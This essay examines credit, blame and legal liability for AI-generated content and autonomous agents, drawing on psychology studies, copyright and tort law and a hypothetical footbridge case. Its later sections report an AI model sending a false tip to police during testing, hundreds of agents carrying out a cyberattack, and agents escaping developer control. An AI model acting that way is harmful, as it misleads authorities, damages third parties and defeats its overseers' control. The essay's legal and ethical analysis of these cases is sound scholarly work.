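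Institutions can seem inconsistent about credit and blame. If the AI system did the work when the result is good, it presumably also did the work when the result is bad.

### What each judgement requires

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that the pattern is justified because credit and blame have different requirements. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

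1. A person deserves blame for a bad outcome if she brought it about recklessly or negligently, even if she didn't intend it.
2. A person deserves credit for a good outcome only if she put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice to bring it about.
3. An AI system can remove most of the effort and talent from producing a text, but whoever publishes the text can still be careless.

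AI use therefore lowers the credit a person can earn without lowering the blame.

Suppose a man types one line into a chatbot and the story it returns wins a prize. He deserves almost no credit as a writer. If he had generated 400 stories and spent a month choosing the best, the second premise would allow him some credit for effort and taste, although the hours would still not count under copyright law. Now suppose the winning story contains two pages from somebody else's novel. He didn't know, but he could have checked before entering the story, so he is to blame.

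A researcher who publishes an AI-written literature review with ten invented references is an even clearer case. AI systems are well known for inventing references, and it is easy to check whether a reference exists. She would have deserved little credit for the review if all the references had been real. If she had looked them all up and replaced the false ones, she would have earned some credit for checking, but readers would probably never have known.

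The journals' rules cover cases that the argument doesn't. Suppose the AI system also made a subtle statistical mistake, and the researcher had two experts check the analysis, but both missed it. She wasn't careless, so the first premise gives no reason to blame her, but the journal would still expect her to correct the paper.

All of this happens without AI too. A politician gets little credit as a writer for a speech that somebody else wrote, but has to apologise if the speechwriter copied it. AI makes such cases far more common. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps" at work, where people supervise AI systems but can't claim the useful results as their own achievements.

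### Do people judge this way?

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants read about a fictional character, Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with a standard chatbot, or generated it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post then either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

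The table shows how many points AI use added or removed compared with writing the post by hand. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the versions without AI.

| Country | Credit, standard chatbot | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard chatbot | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
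| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Only the losses of credit with a standard chatbot and the two British increases in blame are statistically significant. The losses of credit are fairly large, between 0.59 and 0.96 standard deviations. These results mostly support the asymmetry, although the argument doesn't predict that British participants would blame Robin more for using AI. The study can't show how people judge a careful user, because Robin only skimmed the post in every version.

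The personalised model restored most of the credit. In Singapore, too, Robin got 17.6 points more credit with it than with a standard chatbot. Some participants explained that the output drew on Robin's own past work. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar result for paintings in two British studies with 774 participants. It also found that people gave the artist a stronger claim to authorship and commercial rights, but liked the pictures no better.

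Earp and colleagues suggest that authors may therefore find it easier to claim intellectual property in the output of a personalised model. That seems doubtful in the United States, because the Copyright Office asks who determined the expression in each work. If a novelist's ten earlier books shaped a model's style, that does not mean the novelist chose the words of the eleventh. Writers may not feel more like authors either, since *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI undermines their sense of autonomy and ownership.

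### The price of admitting it

Workers who lose credit can also be paid less. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 experiments with 3,846 participants. In one, people imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average, but $33 if the designer had asked to use an AI system, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. The penalty also appeared when participants paid real gig workers, and when the experimenters held the quality of the work constant. People paid less largely because they thought the worker deserved less credit.

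When AI help lowers the credit people get for their work, it doesn't also lower the blame. In *The Bot Made Me Do It*, Magni and Tang (2026) gave 341 business students a colleague's spreadsheet, which was either correct or full of obvious mistakes. The colleague had done the calculations with help from either ChatGPT or a friend. Students held the colleague more responsible when the help came from ChatGPT (5.20 versus 4.87, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations). The more responsible they thought the colleague was, the more harshly they marked poor work.

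Somebody who admits to using AI may therefore earn less if the work is good and get more blame if it is bad. This gives honest people a reason to keep quiet, and probably helps explain why so few journal authors disclose AI use. Institutions could weaken that reason by giving visible credit for checking. For example, a journal could name the author who verified the references.

### Signing what does not feel like one's own

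People who use AI don't always feel entitled to the credit they take. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to publish four postcards from New York on a website. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of a draft by the language model GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 drafts, and were given the last. Participants tended to say that the three AI-generated texts belonged to the AI. But when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned it for each of these cards.

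In a second study, 96 people chose authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 named it. The form probably explains much of the difference between the studies, though they also differed in other ways. When participants believed that a person called Sasha had written the card, 79 named the ghostwriter. That gap is narrow, whereas *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) describes writers as far less likely to credit AI than a human collaborator. Postcards involve no prize or salary, so these participants had little to lose by being honest.

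*Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025), a review of research on collaborative writing, links a weak sense of ownership to less checking for errors. If that is right, the people who contributed least to a text, and so deserve the least credit for it, are also the most likely to publish mistakes they can be blamed for.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

The case for blaming the user assumes she could have done better. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned that assumption for machines that learn. He argued that people are fairly to blame only for what they could control or foresee, and that neither the maker nor the user of such a machine can always predict what it will do. Some harm may therefore be nobody's fault, a situation Matthias called a responsibility gap.

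This objection is weak in the case of the researcher with invented references, who couldn't know which reference would be false but could expect that some would be. The statistical mistake that got past two experts is different. Few people believe that any use of AI is negligent, however carefully the user checks, but that would follow if publishing AI output despite the known risk of unexpected mistakes were enough for blame.

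Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, made almost the opposite complaint in 2019. She argued that somebody does get blamed, usually the person nearest to the failure, even if that person had little control. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She and Matthias can both be right, because his claim is about who deserves blame and hers is about who gets it.

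Recent experiments support Elish when it is unclear who made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. The studies described a two-member team at a bank that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants, without showing which member was at fault. Participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100 (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). They did so even when asked to imagine being that human. Perceived autonomy explained the effect, since participants thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise.

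The human's share of the blame shrinks when people know the AI chose to do harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told roughly 160 people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. The table gives average blame out of 100.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
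| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The last row counts against the view that people assign blame based only on control. The user asked for neither the money nor the crime, yet got as much blame as the user who had asked for money.

An AI system can't pay for damage or resign, so somebody else has to take its share of the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors and divide the fault for AI-related accidents among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The experimenters then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

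In one case, three participants had each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. In 71 of 97 answers, the company did not receive the AI's full share, and some of it went to the user or the victim. Much of that was proportional sharing, but in 26 of 95 answers the user or the victim got more than a proportional share. Shifting blame to a victim goes further than Elish's complaint, because a victim is not operating anything.

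### Taking responsibility by signing

One reply to Matthias is that people can take on responsibility for things that aren't their fault. A woman who guarantees a friend's business loan has done nothing wrong if the business fails, but she owes the money because she agreed to repay it. In the same way, an author who signs a paper agrees to correct it, even if she couldn't have found the error. Signing fills the gap by making her accountable for the error without making her guilty of it. As one American told Earp and colleagues, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

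This gives a second reason for the asymmetry, since people can volunteer to answer for something but not to deserve praise for it. If the friend's business is a bakery and it thrives, the guarantor may deserve thanks for taking a risk, but not credit for the bread, because she didn't bake it.

The reply fails if the signer couldn't realistically refuse. A guarantor can refuse, and Peter LoDuca could have read the cases in his colleague's brief and refused to sign it. A doctor whose employer expects 300 signatures a day may lose her job if she refuses. Her signature then looks more like Elish's crumple zone than a promise.

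It also fails if the signer doesn't understand the work well enough to answer questions about it. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a worker can prompt, review and accept a text without being able to defend it when challenged. She may not remember which ideas were hers. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) argues that human authorship requires a person's own reasons to shape the work as it develops, and that she must be able to reject the direction the system proposes. An engineer in responsible charge has to meet a similar condition before sealing a plan. A guarantor doesn't need to understand the borrower's business because she has promised only money, but an author has promised explanations and corrections.

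Even a willing and competent signer can only retract a paper or return a prize. She can't undo an injury, and she may be unable to pay for one. A company with insurance may be a better guarantor than any of its employees. Utah's arrangement with Doctronic reflects this by putting the responsibility on the company and very little on the named prescriber.

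## Responsibility when an AI agent does the work

A person can take responsibility for work she didn't do by signing it, but an AI agent can finish and publish work before anyone has signed it. Suppose the owner of a garden business in California tells an agent, in one sentence, to design a wooden footbridge that customers can build themselves, write an illustrated guide to it and publish the guide on the firm's website. She goes hiking for the day, and when she returns, the guide is on sale. The agent has chosen the shape of the bridge, devised a new joint that holds without bolts, and written and illustrated forty pages. It has also calculated that the bridge can carry 400 kilograms, when it can carry only 150.

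### One footbridge, five tests

The table applies the American version of each contribution test to the owner. Where there is no single American rule, it uses the most common version.

| Test | Human contributor? | Does the rule still find a responsible human? |
|---|---|---|
| Creative control (copyright in the guide) | No | No |
| Conception (a patent on the joint) | No | Only for a false oath, if she signs one |
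| Accountability (a journal article about the joint) | No | Yes, if she agrees to answer for the article |
| Unaided performance (a design contest that bans outside help) | No | Yes, as the entrant who broke the rules |
| Responsible charge (sealed plans) | No | Yes, if she is an engineer and seals them |

She did less than Jason Allen, who revised his prompts hundreds of times, so nobody owns the text or the drawings. A rival may reprint the guide, including the wrong load. If the British provision on computer-generated works has any effect, it might make her the author because she made the arrangements for the work.

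The owner's claim to the joint is weaker than the chemist's claim to her molecule, because the chemist made and tested fifty candidates, while the owner asked for a bridge and learned about the joint by reading the guide. A German court might still accept the owner as the inventor, because German law requires so little human influence.

The journal's test is the only one of the five that directly requires a responsible person. The owner can act as guarantor by promising to correct the article and answer questions about it, which meets the fourth of the medical editors' criteria. But she does not meet the first, because she made no substantial contribution, so the article has no author.

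An engineer who sealed the plans without reading them would breach their duties anywhere. If the owner were an engineer and checked every calculation afterwards, whether they could seal the plans would depend on the state, as it did for the AI-designed steel frame. If nobody seals the plans, a building department that requires a seal can reject them, but a customer with a stream in their garden may never consult one.

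Under three of the tests, a human is responsible, but only because she did something after the agent finished, such as submitting, entering or sealing. If she does none of these, the guide is still online, but no one is responsible for it under any of the five tests.

### A work without an author can still do harm

Ruling out an AI system as an author doesn't establish that the person who used it is responsible for what it produced, though people often infer this and it is sometimes true. The work may have no author, as American courts found for Stephen Thaler's picture.

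Liability for an injury also doesn't depend on who counts as the author. If a customer builds the bridge, walks across it with a loaded wheelbarrow and breaks a leg, the court will ask who supplied the guide, what care they took and whether the wrong figure caused the fall. The customer's claim is the same whether or not anyone owns the drawings. Copyright and patent rules were written to allocate exclusive rights, and prize and journal rules to allocate credit, not to compensate people for injuries.

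Human authorship doesn't guarantee that anybody pays for harm, either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they consulted a human-written encyclopedia of mushrooms, then picked and ate wild ones. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book and the publisher had no duty to check them.

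The inference probably seems natural because journals exclude AI systems for lack of accountability and hold the human authors responsible. But those authors are responsible because they agreed to be, and they agreed mostly to correct the record. OpenAI could withdraw three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts, and readers needed nothing more, but a retraction wouldn't heal a physical injury.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

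On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and one of those pages was on a police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the message described "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though there had been no sighting, and asked the police to get in touch.

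Nobody at Anthropic wrote the tip or chose the case. The company discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached a homicide detective.

The police objected to the false information and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They also wanted Anthropic to stop its systems from affecting the city's systems without the city's knowledge. They did not need to decide who the author was because they knew the model was Anthropic's.

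Anthropic took responsibility for the false tip by investigating it, publishing a report and informing the White House. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company was also modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Responsibility was easy to assign in one respect, because Anthropic had both developed the model and set it to work, so no separate operator shared the blame. But the police learned of the tip only because the company disclosed it.

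Nobody seems to have paid anything or faced a charge. In Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when one knows one has none. A person who typed the same message would probably have committed that offence. No person at Anthropic had the necessary knowledge, because none of them knew about the message until September.

Carelessness is a different matter. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but they didn't forbid it to fill in and send a form. Whoever wrote them had evidently considered what the model might do on live websites, which would make it hard to argue that nobody could have imagined it sending a stray form. In November four advocacy groups cited the tip in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief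 for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit in which they seek court orders, not damages, against Anthropic and four other AI companies.

### California removes an excuse

Since 1 January 2026, any defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule is a new section of the state's civil code, known by its bill number, AB 316. The law firm Baker Botts describes the result as shifting accountability to the people who built, modified or deployed the system.

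AB 316 takes away a defence but doesn't create a claim. The injured customer still has to rely on existing law, chiefly the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* analysis quotes this rule. Defendants may still dispute that their conduct caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

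In the footbridge case, the customer would probably sue both the owner and the company that developed the agent. The owner sold a load figure that no competent person had checked, which looks careless. The developer would say that the owner should have hired an engineer, and she might reply that the developer had advertised its agent as able to do engineering. AB 316 would stop both of them from blaming the agent but wouldn't settle which of them is liable, so a jury would have to divide the whole loss among the people and companies involved, including the customer if he had overloaded the wheelbarrow.

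Foreseeability will probably decide many of these cases. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during testing. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's office rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests.

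Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, it weakens any claim that a further incident was unforeseeable. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took reasonable care and the agent did damage anyway. Under a negligence rule, this responsibility gap leaves the victim to bear the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Some American senators want to go beyond negligence. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan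 push for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models.

### Manufacturers pay without fault in the European Union

The European Union already makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and extends them to software, including AI systems, whose developers count as manufacturers. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while those already on sale stay under the old rules. The original text gave the 9th, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May.

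An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts may presume one or both if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, which can spare the injured person from having to explain how a neural network works internally. Someone who merely used the product isn't liable under these rules unless she modified it substantially enough to become a manufacturer.

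Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a police department or a company such as Hugging Face can't. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. It also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so if an operator ran her agent on such a model, the directive would not make the model's manufacturer liable.

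The footbridge case shows another limit of the directive, whose preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken a similar view in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The owner's guide looks much like that newspaper column. If she had sold a kit of timber instead, she would be the manufacturer of a defective bridge and would have to pay compensation however carefully she had chosen her agent.

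An injured Austrian customer could try to hold the developer liable by arguing that the AI system is a product and that getting a load wrong by 250 kilograms makes it defective. The developer could reply that the error reached the customer only as information. Courts have not settled which description is right, and the answer will affect liability for much of the harm caused by agents that write things. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue the providers and users of AI systems for carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law still governs claims against users.

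### Why some states deny AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it. In 2022 Idaho barred AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment from having it. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in an AI system.

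These laws matter for compensation because a legal person can be sued. If an agent were a legal person, the garden business could give it a bank account with ten dollars in it and tell the customer with the broken leg to sue the agent. The three states have ruled this out but haven't specified who should pay instead, so that depends on ordinary negligence, contract and product liability law. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by making the owner or user responsible for harm an AI system causes, and its developer responsible only for defects or negligence.

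Even where the law denies AI personhood, an operator can set up a company with ten dollars in it and have that company run the agent. Courts can sometimes make the company's owners pay, but they are reluctant to. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that some American company statutes might even allow a company with no human members, run entirely by software. Requiring insurance would protect victims better in these cases than defining "person".

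### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on who pays for an AI system's mistake was about a small refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

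Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

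The operator paid, and whoever had developed the chatbot played no part in the case. The tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and it found the airline careless, so the case doesn't establish that an operator must pay for mistakes it could not have prevented. But its reasoning fits the footbridge closely. The owner could not defend the figure of 400 kilograms by saying that an agent had put it on her website, or that customers should have done their own calculations.

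*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a similar view in June, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the argument that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities", although no person at Google had written them. Schneier places the case in an older dispute over whether an internet company is more like a telephone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, or a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints.

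### Treating the agent like an employee

Moffatt's chatbot only gave information. An AI agent that orders timber, signs up suppliers and answers complaints is more like a member of staff, and several legal scholars want to adapt the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under that law, an agent can make contracts that bind the person who gives the instructions, called the principal. Employers also pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer selected and supervised them well. American courts can't simply apply these rules to software, because the standard restatement of agency law, published in 2006, requires an agent to be a person and treats computer programs as tools.

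Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law in *Governing AI Agents* mainly to diagnose problems. An agent has discretion over how to do the job, may know things its principal doesn't, and may not serve the principal loyally. Principals usually respond with bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt doubts that these will work on systems that act very fast, in great numbers, and make decisions that are hard to interpret. He therefore argues for new technical and legal arrangements, including liability rules and ways to make agents' activity visible.

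Many laws depend on what somebody intended or knew. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, of Yale Law School, therefore propose treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and holding the people and companies behind them to objective standards of behaviour, so that nobody can reduce their legal duties by replacing an employee with software. This would help with cases like the Philadelphia tip, where the offence requires knowledge that no person had. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), would impose some legal duties on AI agents themselves without giving them rights, although somebody else would still have to pay the damages.

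If courts treated the garden business as the agent's employer, the owner would have to pay the injured customer even if she had chosen a good agent and set sensible limits. The customer would need to show that the agent was acting within its task and fell below the standard expected of a competent designer. The agent was clearly acting within its task, because the owner told it to publish the guide. Anthropic's July instructions would lead to the same finding, since they asked the model to perform tasks on webpages and left form submissions open. The question would be harder if the owner's agent had posted false reviews of a rival's bridges unprompted.

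The main objection is that operators don't control an AI agent the way employers control employees. The developer, not the owner, can retrain the model or examine how it calculates loads. An employer's rule would still make the owner pay first, and the terms of service may limit what she can recover from the developer. A garden business can't negotiate those terms as a large airline can. Holding the developer liable as well would answer much of this objection, but it would also make developers pay for uses they never heard about.

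| Law, ruling or proposal | Who pays | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 with ordinary negligence law | Developer, modifier or operator, according to fault | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including an AI developer | A defect that caused the damage |
| Personhood laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | Not specified, but not the AI system | Whatever other laws require |
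| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The operator | Reliance on careless information |
| Employer's liability adapted to AI agents | The operator, as principal | Substandard conduct within the agent's task |

### Attaching a name to the agent

All these routes require the victim to find somebody to sue. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving AI systems identifiers that people dealing with them could use to look up relevant information. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes building on existing website login systems so that a user could give an agent a digital credential showing who delegated the task and what the agent was allowed to do. AICID, the proposed identifier for AI scientists, applies the same idea to research papers.

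If the Philadelphia site had required such a credential, the police could have contacted Anthropic the next morning. But requiring a verified identity for every form would also turn away human witnesses who are afraid to give their names, and tip lines usually allow anonymity for this reason. If a site asked only agents for credentials, an agent without one could pass as an anonymous human witness.

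A credential also identifies the person who started the agent, but that person may be unable to stop it. Nobody can follow 700 agents at once for two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice one form. An employee named on the credential would presumably have noticed no sooner, and could have become the moral crumple zone for a test others had designed. Doctronic's agreement with Utah protects its named prescriber from being blamed in this way.

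For a large company, it makes more sense to separate the two jobs. The company, with its insurance, would be liable for what the agent does. The named human would have access to a record of the agent's actions and the authority to halt it or refuse to start it, and she would answer only for how she used those powers. The owner of the garden business has to do both jobs herself. She could have kept control fairly cheaply by telling the agent to stop before publishing, then paying an engineer to check the load.
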